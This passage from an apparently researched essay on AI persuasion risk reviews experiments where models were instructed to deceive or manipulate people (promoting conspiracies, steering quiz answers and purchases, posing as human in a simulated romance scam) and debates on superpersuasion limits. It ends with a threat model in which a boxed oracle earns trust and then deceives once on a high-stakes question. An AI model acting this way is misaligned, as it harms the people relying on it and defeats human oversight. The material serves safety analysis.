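Slowing the replies may even help a persuader that plans ahead. The 90-second delay in the debater experiment removed an advantage of models that answered immediately, but an oracle could use those 90 seconds to compare thousands of possible conversations. Length limits would restrict how much it could send, but not how carefully it chose its words. An operator worried about this kind of planning would need to limit computation as well as text.

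Resetting the oracle after every question also protects the target less than it seems to if they keep notes or return with the same problem. The reset prevents the oracle from building a strategy around the target's past replies, but it doesn't erase their memory of earlier advice or their trust in the oracle.

### What a flat curve leaves open

A flat curve for current methods does not set an upper bound on untried ones, because the curves above show what happens when researchers vary one input and hold the rest roughly fixed. Conversation proved much more effective than a single message from the same model, even though the single-message results in 2024 could have suggested that AI persuasion was close to its limit. The size curve could not have shown this because every persuader on it sent only one message. An untried method could likewise raise the effect without contradicting any existing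 measurement.

But this is true of every flat curve, including those for abilities that have reached their limit, so it doesn't make a stronger method more likely. Proposed methods also have a mixed record. Imitating successful conversations and recasting arguments in moral terms both sounded promising but failed, and demographic targeting added little. Evidence for a stronger method would have to come from a trial with people, such as one in which a model that rehearsed its conversations was clearly more persuasive than the same model without rehearsal.

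## From changed opinions to acts that cost the target

AI's measured lead over human persuaders is mostly in changing opinions. AI also did better than canvassers at raising money for charity, but the sums were tiny. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier work found a conversation's effect on attitudes can be unrelated to its effect on behaviour. Other researchers have tested outcomes closer to harm, such as whether AI can get people to believe falsehoods, give wrong answers that cost them money or agree to requests from a stranger met online. Few of these experiments include a human persuader, so most can show that AI influences people but not that it does so better than a person would.

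### False beliefs

A false belief may do no harm by itself, but most frauds depend on one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A language model then argued for or against the theory, as the researchers had instructed, and the participant rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed about nine in ten theories as false.

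A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version still raised belief by 11.9 points. In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. Despite the instruction to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points.

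No human persuader took part, so these figures can't show that the models are more persuasive than people. The targets had also picked theories they already half believed, so the models didn't have to overcome a firm view. Even then, the version without safeguards moved only 7% of people by 40 points or more towards the theory.

Telling standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6. In the political experiments described earlier, telling a model to make up information had not made it more persuasive. The subject probably explains the difference, since there are true arguments on both sides of a debate about pensions but few for a plot that never happened. In about 15% of conversations, the constrained model didn't argue for the theory at all. When it did, its effect was 64% of the standard model's, often because it chose suggestive facts and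 left out their context. An oracle that never lied could mislead someone in the same way.

After hearing the case for a theory, participants talked to a second AI that rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, their belief ended up 5.8 points lower than it started. A second opinion can evidently undo this kind of persuasion, but the target has to think to ask for one before acting. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, while frequent AI users changed theirs less. The people most likely to act on an oracle's answer without checking it may also be the easiest to mislead.

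In the last experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. The three models that promoted the theories raised the proportion of people willing to post in favour by only 4 to 9 percentage points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. The risk to their reputation seems to have been enough to hold many people back, although posting a conspiracy theory puts little else at risk.

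### Why a lead in opinions may not carry over

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured opinions and acts in the same experiments. Its two studies included 14,779 British adults. Some talked for about seven minutes with an AI that urged them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A control group talked with an AI about something neutral. To sign, people had to visit a separate website and enter their name and email address. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

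Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the versions of the AI that changed opinion most also won the most signatures, as we would expect if people signed because the AI had changed their minds. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and type of conversation in the first study, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither differed reliably from zero.

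Correlations based on so few points are very imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so there could easily be a moderate link. The eight strategies also had similar effects on signatures, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which leaves little variation for opinion to explain. And a person's opinions and actions could still be related even if the correlation across strategies is near zero. In Costello and colleagues' last experiment, people whose belief in a theory rose more also tended to become more willing to spread it, with a correlation of 0.41.

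The results for information are better evidence that opinions and acts respond to different things. In the second study, supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinion and the worst for winning signatures. In both studies, the amount people said they had learned closely tracked the change in opinion but was not reliably related to signing. Asking people to plan how they would act won more signatures than supplying facts did, as did leading them from a small commitment to a larger one, and combining all the strategies won the most.

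This undermines the simplest way of extrapolating from the debater experiments, which is to assume that AI's 8.2-point lead over ordinary people converts into extra acts at a fixed rate. That lead seems to depend largely on facts. If facts do little to make people act, AI's lead in getting people to act could be smaller, or it could be larger if AI is also better at whatever does make them act. The donation result shows that AI can have some lead when the act costs the target little.

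Slowing an oracle down might also protect people less than the debater experiments suggest. The limits that removed AI's lead in those experiments also left it less room for facts. If people's acts depend mainly on something other than facts, the same limits could do less to protect their savings than their opinions. No one has tested this.

An exploratory result about who signed may be the most important one for harmful acts. The changes in opinion came mainly from people who had not supported the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The AI had mostly persuaded willing people to do something they hadn't got round to. People asked to give up their savings don't already want to, so the effect on acts that the target opposes is probably far smaller than the 20 percentage points found for signatures.

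### Wrong answers that cost money

People taking a quiz for money don't want to give wrong answers, whereas people who sign a petition may be glad they did. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used such a quiz to compare AI with paid human persuaders in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. In the main study, 888 people answered ten questions and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Some worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with one of 354 people who could earn a bonus for persuading them. On each question, the software told the persuader whether to argue for the right answer or a wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be human or AI, and that its advice might not be helpful.

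This is close to the chess player's problem with a possibly hostile adviser. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time if the persuader was Claude and 35.4% of the time if it was a human. That is a difference of 10.3 percentage points (95% interval 5.9 to 14.8), or an odds ratio of about 1.5.

Those percentages include answers that people would have got wrong anyway, since those who worked alone missed about 30% of the questions. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Accuracy was 70.2% for people working alone, 62.4% with a deceptive human and 55.1% with a deceptive Claude. Claude therefore lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, about twice the 7.8-point drop with a paid human.

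Some of this may again be due to length, since Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders wrote 14. In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues found a stronger link with words expressing complete certainty, such as "absolutely". People who have no other way to check an answer may take confidence as a sign of knowledge.

The lead varied between models. In a follow-up study, Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek v3's results with those of the human persuaders in the main study on the same types of question. DeepSeek had no reliable lead overall or when it argued for right answers. When it argued for wrong answers, it succeeded 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for humans, a smaller lead than Claude's.

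The models' lead over human persuaders also shrank as the quiz went on. Across honest and deceptive attempts combined, Claude began about 13 points ahead, and its lead fell by about 1 point per question, to about 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek's lead fell from about 7 points to zero by the end, while the human persuaders did not become less effective.

Quiz takers seem to have learned to distrust Claude. After it argued for a wrong answer while they remained at least 80% sure of the right one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human made almost no difference. An oracle that often deceived people would probably lose their trust too, but if it gave good advice for months before deceiving them once, they would have no earlier deception to learn from.

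The first version of the paper had a more sweeping title, *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. Clark reported it in *Import AI 414* in 2025 under the heading "Superpersuasion is here". The current title, about when and why AI is more persuasive, suits the results better. Even where Claude was strongest, most quiz takers rejected the wrong answer, though they had little reason to hold on to their own view of a trivia question. A person deciding whether to hand over savings already has the money and can refuse without knowing any facts.

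### Steering a purchase

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a book to receive after the experiment. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some readers used a search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, and 22.4% of them chose one, about what chance would produce. Others chatted with one of five AI models. When the model had instructions to promote sponsored books, 61.2% of readers chose one.

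A chatbot that only showed sponsored books first did little better than the search page, so persuasion caused most of this difference. But the experiment didn't test a human bookseller, who might also have sold far more than the search page did.

A clear "Sponsored" label, with a warning beforehand, reduced the figure only to 55.5%, and that drop could be due to chance. This suggests that labels may do little to protect people from a persuasive AI, although this one told readers only that someone was promoting the book, not that anything was wrong with it. Readers might have paid more attention to a warning that they would lose money.

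The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so on average they were as good as the others, and readers who chose one got it free and lost nothing. Afterwards, readers could keep their book or take $1 instead. Depending on the group, 30% to 39% kept the book, and the differences between groups weren't reliable. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced active persuasion.

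Salvi and colleagues therefore measured how easily AI can steer someone who wants a book and doesn't much care which one. They didn't ask the models to argue against taking the dollar, so we can't tell from the study whether an AI could sell the same person a book they didn't want.

### Harmful advice

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 participants imaginary problems with money or relationships. Each problem had one good solution and three that would harm the person choosing, such as paying for a product that didn't exist or blaming oneself for a quarrel. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI. One version of the AI tried to help, a second secretly promoted a harmful option, and a third did the same but was also given a list of psychological tactics.

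With the second version, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of the emotional cases, compared with 12.8% for the helpful AI. In the financial cases, the paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, while its results section gives 61.4% and 28.3%. The financial gap is between 26 and 33 percentage points, depending on which figures are right. The list of tactics did not raise the rate of harmful choices.

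These gaps overstate the harm the manipulative AI did, because the helpful AI improved people's choices. In the financial cases, the helpful AI led people to switch to the best option 31.7% of the time. Someone with no adviser would probably have done worse than people with the helpful AI and better than those with the manipulative one. The stakes were also imaginary, and more than a quarter of financial choices became harmful even with the helpful AI, which suggests that many participants weren't thinking hard or couldn't easily tell the options apart.

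*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger set of experiments by a Google DeepMind team, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro tried to influence their views on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. The control group read cards that also favoured one side. At the end, participants could put what they believed was real bonus money towards a campaign donation, the fund plan they had chosen or a trial of the supplement.

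Changes in belief would again have been a poor guide to what people did with their money. Gemini changed beliefs more than the cards did on at least one measure in every subject, but the investment task was the only one in which it reliably increased the number of people who committed money. In the policy task, more people agreed to sign a petition, but donations did not reliably increase. In the health task, Gemini had no reliable effect on either of the acts the researchers measured.

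The investment result is hard to count as harm, because a sensible person could take that bet. The bonus was about one dollar or pound, and participants understood that investing it might double it, leave it unchanged or halve it. The control group read cards instead of talking to anyone, so some of the effect may come from having a conversation, whether with an AI or a human.

Neither study supports the idea that manipulation works through obvious pressure. When Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency, it used them in 30.3% of its replies on public policy, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. The extra tactics mostly didn't make it more successful, and conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less change. In Sabour and colleagues' study, over three-quarters of participants found the manipulative versions helpful.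 A person watching for threats and flattery could therefore easily miss bad advice that seems helpful.

Akbulut and colleagues also found that results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Most of the other evidence comes from Britain and the United States, so an estimate for a "typical person" is really an estimate for people in those countries.

### A week with a stranger

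In a romance-baiting scam, fraudsters befriend someone online for weeks or months, then draw them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, simulated the friendship with 22 participants, mostly from a university. For seven days, each participant messaged two partners, believing both were people. One was a human operator and the other was an AI agent instructed to deny being an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded 46% of the time and the humans 18%. Participants also trusted the AI more.

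The odds ratio is about 3.9, the AI's largest lead over human persuaders in any of these experiments, but it comes from only about ten successes for the AI and four for the human. If the two sets of requests were independent, the 95% interval would run from roughly 1 to 15. The human also promoted a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, so some participants may have preferred the productivity tool itself. The human operators weren't real scammers, who might have done better.

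Participants praised the AI as a good listener, and most sent it far more messages than they sent the human. It also restarted the conversation after long silences. Its lead probably didn't come from longer or faster messages, since they were usually 10 to 30 words long and the software added delays of up to several minutes. Gaining trust by listening fits the petition results, in which facts did little to make people act, but it depends on a week of contact with someone who seems to be human. A declared AI with two hours would have much less opportunity to build that trust.

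Installing an app is also much easier to agree to than sending money, and Gressel and colleagues caution that the 46% doesn't predict financial losses. Their interviews with 145 people who had worked in or around scam operations explain why. About 87% of the staff in one large operation contacted victims and built trust. More senior people then took over to get the money, often letting victims make small real withdrawals first to win their confidence. The experiment tested the AI on a version of the first job, but an oracle would also have to do the second.

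### Delusion and self-harm after long use

Ethics rules keep participants' losses in experiments small, but people have come to serious harm during long use of ordinary chatbots. *DelusionEval* (2026) describes a growing clinical literature on psychiatric harm associated with such use. Researchers have suggested that feedback loops play a part. For example, a person might mention an unusual belief to a chatbot that tends to agree with its users, and its agreement might strengthen the belief. Liu and colleagues note that collections of reported AI harms also include cases of chatbots assisting suicide.

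*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines conversations submitted by people who said chatbots had harmed them. In every user's logs, the chatbot claimed romantic feelings or strong friendship for the user and misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Many users came to believe the chatbot was conscious or had hidden powers.

These cases show that severe outcomes occur, but we can't use them to estimate the rate among typical people. The researchers looked for people who had come to harm, and they say their sample isn't representative. We would also need to know how many people talk to chatbots just as much without becoming ill. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a feature found in every harmful conversation is also common in harmless ones.

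The cause is disputed too. A chatbot might produce a delusion, worsen one that had already begun, or just be where a person who is becoming ill spends their time. Some users would develop delusions even if they never used a chatbot. If 500 million people use chatbots and this is true of one in 10,000 of them in a given year, that would be 50,000 users a year, and many of their delusions would appear in their chat logs. Even in these cases, a chatbot that agrees with a delusion could make the illness much worse.

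The cases also don't measure how well deliberate persuasion works, because nobody is known to have instructed these chatbots to cause harm. Like Blake Lemoine's belief that LaMDA was sentient, they are examples of influence without a motive, though the harm was far greater. They are most relevant to people who consult an oracle every day for months, especially those who are already unwell, and much less relevant to a healthy adult in a single conversation.

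### The case nobody has tested

No study has tested whether an AI can talk a typical, informed adult into an act with a severe cost that the person understands. The quiz takers lost money, but only because they didn't know their answers were wrong. Donors to Save the Children knew what they were giving up, but it was at most £1. In a 2026 test, an open-source software maintainer resisted pressure from an AI agent, but one case isn't enough to estimate a rate.

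Researchers could get somewhat closer by asking people beforehand which uses of their own money they would regard as a loss, having an AI or a human argue for one of those uses, and cancelling any payment at the last moment. An ethics committee might accept this for $200 but probably not for someone's life savings, because even a cancelled transfer could cause great distress.

Studying rare acts would also require very large samples. Suppose a human persuader succeeds with 1% of targets and an AI with 2%. An experiment would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.2%, it would need about 23,500 in each group, more than took part in both petition studies combined. With 22 people in each group, as in the romance study, researchers would most likely see no successes from either persuader.

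## Arguments about the limits of persuasion

No experiment has tested whether people can be talked into severe losses that they understand, so writers estimating how persuasive an AI could become have to argue from history, evolution and analogy. Much of this debate has taken place on LessWrong. The two sides often argue about different things, because they use "superpersuasion" for anything from slightly better salesmanship to complete control of another person's body.

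### Five levels of persuasion

One LessWrong writer has sorted the possibilities into five levels.

| Level | How persuasive the AI is | What it could get someone to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Less than a friend or a reasonably good salesman | Accept a well-supported idea that it explains |
| 2. Ordinary human | About as much as a friend who really wants something, or the best salesman at a local car dealership | Buy a more expensive car than they had planned |
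| 3. Charismatic leader | About as much as the most persuasive people in history | Devote their life to a cause they had no interest in |
| 4. Hypnotic | Much more than any human, but still within limits | Do something they would never normally do |
| 5. Arbitrary control | Without limit | Move an arm an inch to the left on hearing a noise |

The fourth level has two forms. In the first, an AI might be no more persuasive with any one person than a great leader, but speak to millions of people separately and tailor its message to each. In the second, it might influence individuals by means nobody else understands. The writer would be surprised if anything beyond the first form were possible. That form depends on having many listeners, so in a conversation with one person it amounts to level three.

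People who seem to disagree often have different levels in mind. Some sceptics mainly deny level five, while many believers claim only that an AI could persuade somewhat better than the best humans, and both can be right. Another LessWrong writer thought for a year and a half that superpersuasion made no sense unless it meant hypnosis or drugs, until a friend pointed out that blackmail, bribery and deception also counted.

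The levels are a poor guide to the risk to a typical person. Fraudsters with ordinary human skill already take people's savings, so serious harm doesn't require anything above level two. A leader can reach level three by transforming the lives of one listener in fifty. The scale describes how far a persuader can move the people it persuades, but an estimate must also account for how many people it persuades.

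### Whether the best persuader so far is the best possible

The blogger nostalgebraist could imagine an AI matching L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but doubted that it could become a "super-Hubbard" who attracted people with no taste for cults. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that the highest level anyone has observed is rarely the highest possible, so we should assume there is no limit at that level unless experiment or theory gives a reason to expect one. Nobody has given such a reason for persuasion, so the best persuader in history is probably not the best possible.

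Alexander compares this to temperature. Socrates might have thought that nothing could get much colder than a winter's day in Athens, but physicists later found that absolute zero is far colder. Alexander also thinks Hubbard is the wrong record to start from. He ranks Hitler above Hubbard, because Hitler joined a party that had 55 members, by Alexander's account, and went on to rule Germany. He ranks Muhammad, a merchant who ruled Arabia by the time he died, above Hitler, though he doesn't call Muhammad manipulative. Alexander worries about the level above Muhammad.

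The best reply is that these careers don't measure persuasive skill. One LessWrong writer argues that famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, and that we have no good examples of anyone doing it repeatedly in different political conditions. If charisma were a general skill, it should have worked elsewhere too. Rasputin's great influence over the last Russian tsar and his wife depended heavily on their belief that he could heal their sick son.

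Luck can also produce careers that look like genius. Suppose 10,000 equally talented agitators each need five lucky breaks to take power, and each break has a one in five chance of happening. About three of them would get all five, and their biographers would probably credit them with an extraordinary gift.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a LessWrong essay, answers that dictators did more than get lucky. Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out, and Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance. An AI could also wait for a crisis, or support many ambitious people at once and concentrate on those who made progress. This is a good reply about conquering a country, but an oracle in one conversation with one person can't wait for a war or move on to someone more promising. If the same person consulted it for years, it could wait for a divorce or job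 loss.

Alexander's argument therefore gives a reason to expect that persuasion could go beyond what the best human can do, but little idea of how far. Absolute zero also shows that limits exist, and we can't tell from a record alone how close we are to one.

### Whether persuasion has a low ceiling

The writer who attributes charisma to circumstance also argues that persuasion probably has a low skill ceiling. Noughts and crosses has a low ceiling because nobody can play it much better than a bright child, while in chess a tiny group of players beats everyone else. High ceilings are typical of activities with clear rules, little noise and an objective measure of success, and persuasion has none of these. In sales, the writer says, success beyond a basic level of skill depends on finding the right customers and making many attempts.

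However, skill can help over many attempts even when noise makes each result hard to predict. A good poker player loses many hands but still makes money over a year. A small edge would likewise add up for an oracle with thousands of users, though any single user might well resist.

The debater experiments also count against this argument. An AI writing at full speed did better than all the human persuaders, even though the small differences between the humans had seemed to suggest a low limit on persuasion.

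One commenter accepted the argument for speeches to a crowd but not for private conversation, because a persuader who knows someone well could exploit inconsistencies in what they want. Suppose a man prefers a beach holiday to a city break, a city break to a walking tour, and a walking tour to a beach holiday. A travel agent could charge him a small fee for each swap until he had paid a great deal for the holiday he started with. Real people's preferences are inconsistent enough to make the first swap or two plausible, but most people would notice the pattern before they lost their savings. Inconsistent preferences therefore explain small losses better than large ones.

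### Combining every advantage

Another blogger finds it absurd to think that humans are near the limit. He starts with an AI that imitates the best human persuaders and adds five advantages:

- it correctly reads every signal the target gives
- it has unlimited time to think
- it has a vast store of knowledge
- it rehearses the conversation against simulated people
- it never makes a stupid or emotional mistake

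He concludes that such a system would be a "persuasion monster" and that the only open question is how soon developers could build one. He admits that he failed to persuade the sceptics he was arguing with.

These advantages would almost certainly make an AI a better persuader, but the argument doesn't show that they would make it a "monster". A text-only channel removes the target's face and voice, which carry many of the signals. In the experiments described earlier, training models to imitate successful conversations made them barely more persuasive, and nobody has shown that rehearsing with simulated people helps a model persuade real ones.

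Even large relative gains can leave a rare event rare. If each of the five advantages multiplied the odds of success by 1.5, together they would multiply the odds by about 7.6. If a human persuader succeeded with one person in a thousand, an AI with all five advantages would succeed with between seven and eight in a thousand, and would still fail with more than 99% of people.

A different argument avoids this problem by starting from the variety of human persuaders:

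1. Each very effective salesman, politician or cult leader fails with most people, but most people would give in to at least one of them.
2. An AI could have the skills of all of them.
3. It could tell which skills to use on a particular person.
4. So it could persuade most people.

The first premise depends on how much the persuaders' successes overlap, which nobody has measured. Suppose twenty persuaders each succeed with 4% of people. If no two of them succeed with the same person, an AI with all their skills could persuade 80%. If their successes are independent, it could persuade 56%. If they all succeed with the same easily persuaded people, it could persuade only 4%.

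*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* cites as proof that people are already easy to manipulate the users who developed delusions during long use of chatbots. The essay concedes that these users are probably more mentally ill than average, but predicts that more typical people will become susceptible as models improve. That may happen, but the current cases could just as well come from a small group of people who are vulnerable to many kinds of influence.

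The third premise, which believers usually leave unstated, matters just as much, because an AI that picked one of the twenty styles at random would be back to 4%. It could try several in a long conversation, but a clumsy first attempt might put the target on guard against the rest.

The second premise treats skills as separate from the people who have them. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* notes that words that work for a large, frightening man may not work for a child or an AI. Many human persuaders also have something to trade. A car salesman can offer a test drive, an employer can offer a salary, and a mother who wants flowers can be visibly hurt if none arrive. An oracle can offer only its answers, though good answers can be very valuable.

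One sceptic adds that persuasion has hardly improved since GPT-4o, because developers have no cheap way to measure how persuasive a reply is and so can't train for it. The claim about progress looks doubtful, since newer models raised belief in conspiracy theories by more than GPT-4o had in earlier experiments. A developer with enough money could also measure persuasiveness. Beth Barnes calculates in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour to have 30 million ten-minute conversations with an AI and then report their opinions. That is more than 500 times the number used to train the reward model described earlier. Barnes concedes that these reports may not match how people later act.

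### Ten words

In a 2023 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the economist Bryan Caplan said that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said. He seems to think that words affect people through their reasons and feelings, and that no ten words could supply a reason or feeling strong enough to overcome the wish to live, however intelligent the speaker.

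Caplan's example is convincing for a person who understands what the words are meant to achieve. But words can also kill by misinforming people. "The bridge ahead is safe, so just keep on driving" is ten words long, and a driver who trusts the speaker may drive into a river without wanting to die. The example therefore supports a low limit on harm that the target recognises, but not on harm from false information.

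An oracle would usually have far more than ten words, and Caplan thinks long exposure can change people's views. Earlier in the same interview, he said it is very hard for a psychologically normal person to follow a heavily biased news source for a long time without absorbing its views, even if they know about the bias. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who imagines a school that gives its pupils a grossly false picture of Jews by teaching them only true stories of wrongdoing by Jews.

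Caplan's wider reason for doubting dramatic claims about AI is that such claims have a poor record. Yudkowsky had already answered an earlier version of this argument in a reply that Caplan (2016) published on his blog. The reply concerns AI risk in general, but its reasoning also applies to persuasion. Yudkowsky argues that human brains have produced all of history so far, so its regularities may not hold for other kinds of mind. He compares this to drawing billiard balls from one barrel and then switching to another. In persuasion, though, only the persuader is a new kind of mind. The target still has a human brain, and thousands of years of refusals are evidence about how human brains respond.

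### Half the pieces

The writer who proposed the five levels argues that a severe enough restriction can cancel any advantage in intelligence, because results depend on what someone can do as well as on how well they think. In the writer's example, a superhuman chess program that starts with half its pieces will lose to a mediocre player. An AI that can send only 500 words is similarly restricted, and the writer doubts that it could talk an ordinary person into killing a relative.

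The principle is sound, and it is why safety designs limit an oracle's answers. But we can't work out from it how strict those limits must be. The limits on length and speed in the debater experiments cancelled the AI's lead over expert persuaders, but probably not its lead over average ones.

Chess also differs from advice in a way that favours the oracle. A chess player knows that the opponent wants to win and checks every move for a trap, while someone who consults an oracle believes it is on their side and so may follow its suggestions.

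The same writer offers prisons as real-life evidence. Prisoners have strong motives, years of contact with their guards and the use of their faces and voices, yet they generally can't talk their way out. This is good evidence that an organisation can resist human persuaders, but weaker evidence about a typical person alone with an oracle, since guards have training, colleagues and rules that make a release hard to arrange even for a guard who wants to help.

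### Adversarial inputs

The strongest version of level five comes from a comparison with artificial neural networks. An attacker who knows a network's internal settings can often make it classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. If brains have similar weaknesses, some odd sequence of words might make a person do almost anything.

A simple model shows why the attack works on networks. Suppose a network scores a picture by multiplying each pixel's brightness by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who knows the weights changes every pixel by a small amount ε, making it brighter where the weight is positive and darker where it is negative. The score then rises by

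ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If an image has 100,000 pixels and the weights average 0.01 in size, changing each pixel by only 0.01 raises the score by 10. Each change is too small to see, but they all raise the score. Real networks are more complicated, but attackers can calculate the best direction to change each pixel in much the same way.

The comparison between image-recognition networks and brains fails in several ways. Nobody can read the strengths of the connections in a living person's brain, so an attacker can't calculate which changes to a message would make it more persuasive. An attacker can also test millions of pictures on an unchanging copy of a network, whereas a person remembers earlier attempts and may walk away. Making 100,000 tiny adjustments to an image's pixels can fool a network, but it wouldn't sway someone reading text, because readers take in the words and ignore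 the exact shade of the pixels. Finally, an attack on a network only has to produce one wrong label, while someone who empties a bank account has to take several steps and can have doubts at each one.

An attacker could try to get around these problems by finding a weakness in a simulated person and using it on a real one. Attacks on one network sometimes work on another, but the writer who proposed the levels compares people to two computers that show the same picture, though one runs Windows and the other Linux. An attack on one would usually fail on the other, and someone looking at the screens could tell little about what is going on inside.

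Supporters of level five can reply that every act a person is capable of must follow from some state of the brain. That is probably true, but it is hard to find that state and produce it with words. Researchers have triggered seizures in rats by inserting proteins that made particular brain cells respond to light, then shining light on them. Even with that much access, they produced a seizure, which is a breakdown of normal activity and probably much easier to produce than a purposeful act. Barnes notes that brain damage can leave people certain that impostors have replaced their family, so the brain can hold a conviction against all evidence. But she thinks it would be much harder to induce a chosen belief.

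The possibility that some ten-word sequence would have a bizarre effect on a given person should add very little to an estimate. Nobody can rule it out, but a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁴³ such sequences, and an oracle has no way to search them without the person's brain to test them on.

### What evolution has already done

Mercier's case for vigilance was that evolution made people careful listeners. Barnes argues that it also made them good persuaders, so few easy tricks should be left to discover. She adds that past attempts to find such tricks failed, including MKUltra, the CIA's programme of research into mind control, though her impression is that this research wasn't especially careful. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that AI should overtake people at mathematics long before it does so at persuasion, because evolution optimised the human mind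 for persuasion but not for mathematics.

The same commenter had doubts about this, because language models already write persuasive legal arguments and forum posts. Another commenter replied that a persuader could rehearse on a simulation of the target. Human persuasion could not have evolved this way, because our ancestors had to try their arguments on people who would remember them. Nobody has yet shown that such a simulation would be good enough.

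Barnes's argument also has a more practical limit, because she concludes only that people should be hard to influence in important ways through short interactions with parties they don't trust. Evolution also favoured learning from people who knew more, since someone who never relied on a better-informed adviser would have lost a great deal. Defences that work against strangers therefore may not work against a trusted source.

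Many people may already judge the source more than the argument. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* includes a prediction that AI systems will one day produce the most convincing argument for any conclusion and any audience, so that nobody can safely join a discussion. It also raises the possibility that most people already live in such a world, where they can't safely take clever arguments at face value and so ignore them and judge the speaker instead. This habit would protect people well from an eloquent stranger but could leave them vulnerable to an oracle that has always been right.

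### An oracle that has been right before

Cody Rushing's *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) argues that it is a mistake to imagine AI persuasion as the work of a salesman. The AI will usually give correct and valuable advice, so people will have every reason to believe it. Barnes had described a similar route in 2021, with an assistant that people trust on questions they can't check because it has been right on those they can. Put together, the argument goes like this:

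1. An oracle answers many questions that the user can check, and its answers are right.
2. The user comes to rely on it for questions they can't check.
3. On one of those questions, it gives a harmful answer.
4. The user follows this answer for the same reason as all the others.

An oracle would not need eloquence to get someone to act against their interests. A retired teacher might ask it about her taxes for two years and find it right every time. When she then asks where to put her pension, it names a fund that it predicts will fail. That one sentence is enough to get her to invest, and she never feels pushed to act against her own wishes.

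Rushing's example is a busy politician whose AI falsely claims that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining him. He has learned to listen to the AI because he once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. A report and letters from constituents seem to confirm the claim about the adviser, but they also come from the AI or depend on it. When he asks for the case against the claim, the AI gives him the weakest counterarguments it can find, and the lie looks like the surprising things it has told him that were true.

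Only part of this story applies to an oracle. Rushing imagines an AI that has spread throughout a government and can shape what the politician's staff and voters tell him. An oracle confined to one controlled channel can't send letters or write reports for other people. But it can still rely on its record of correct answers and choose which evidence to mention.

Trust also makes up for persuasive effects that fade. Barnes points out that an AI doesn't need to change someone's mind permanently if they prefer its advice to other people's and come back before the effect wears off.

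A record of correct answers is strong evidence of knowledge, but it can be poor evidence of good intentions. Let h be the user's initial probability that the oracle is hostile, and r the chance that a hostile oracle would produce the record the user has seen. If an honest oracle is always right, the probability after seeing the record is

h × r / (h × r + 1 − h)

Suppose h is 10%, and a hostile oracle would deceive at random in 5% of its answers. Its chance of giving a hundred answers without deceiving anyone would be only 0.6%, so a perfect record would reduce the probability of hostility to about 0.07%. But if a hostile oracle would save its deception for a question that mattered, r is 1 and the probability stays at 10% even after a hundred correct answers.

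Suppose honest advice would make the teacher $2,000 better off and deceptive advice would cost her $100,000. She gains on average by following the advice only if the chance of deception is below 2,000/102,000, or about 2%. If she has mistaken a record of knowledge for a record of good intentions, she will think the chance is far below that and follow the advice.

Resetting the oracle after every question wouldn't prevent this, because the user would still remember its record. The oracle would only need to recognise the major questions and answer those falsely. It may not have a reason to do this, and the designs described earlier that remove its motive would help here too.

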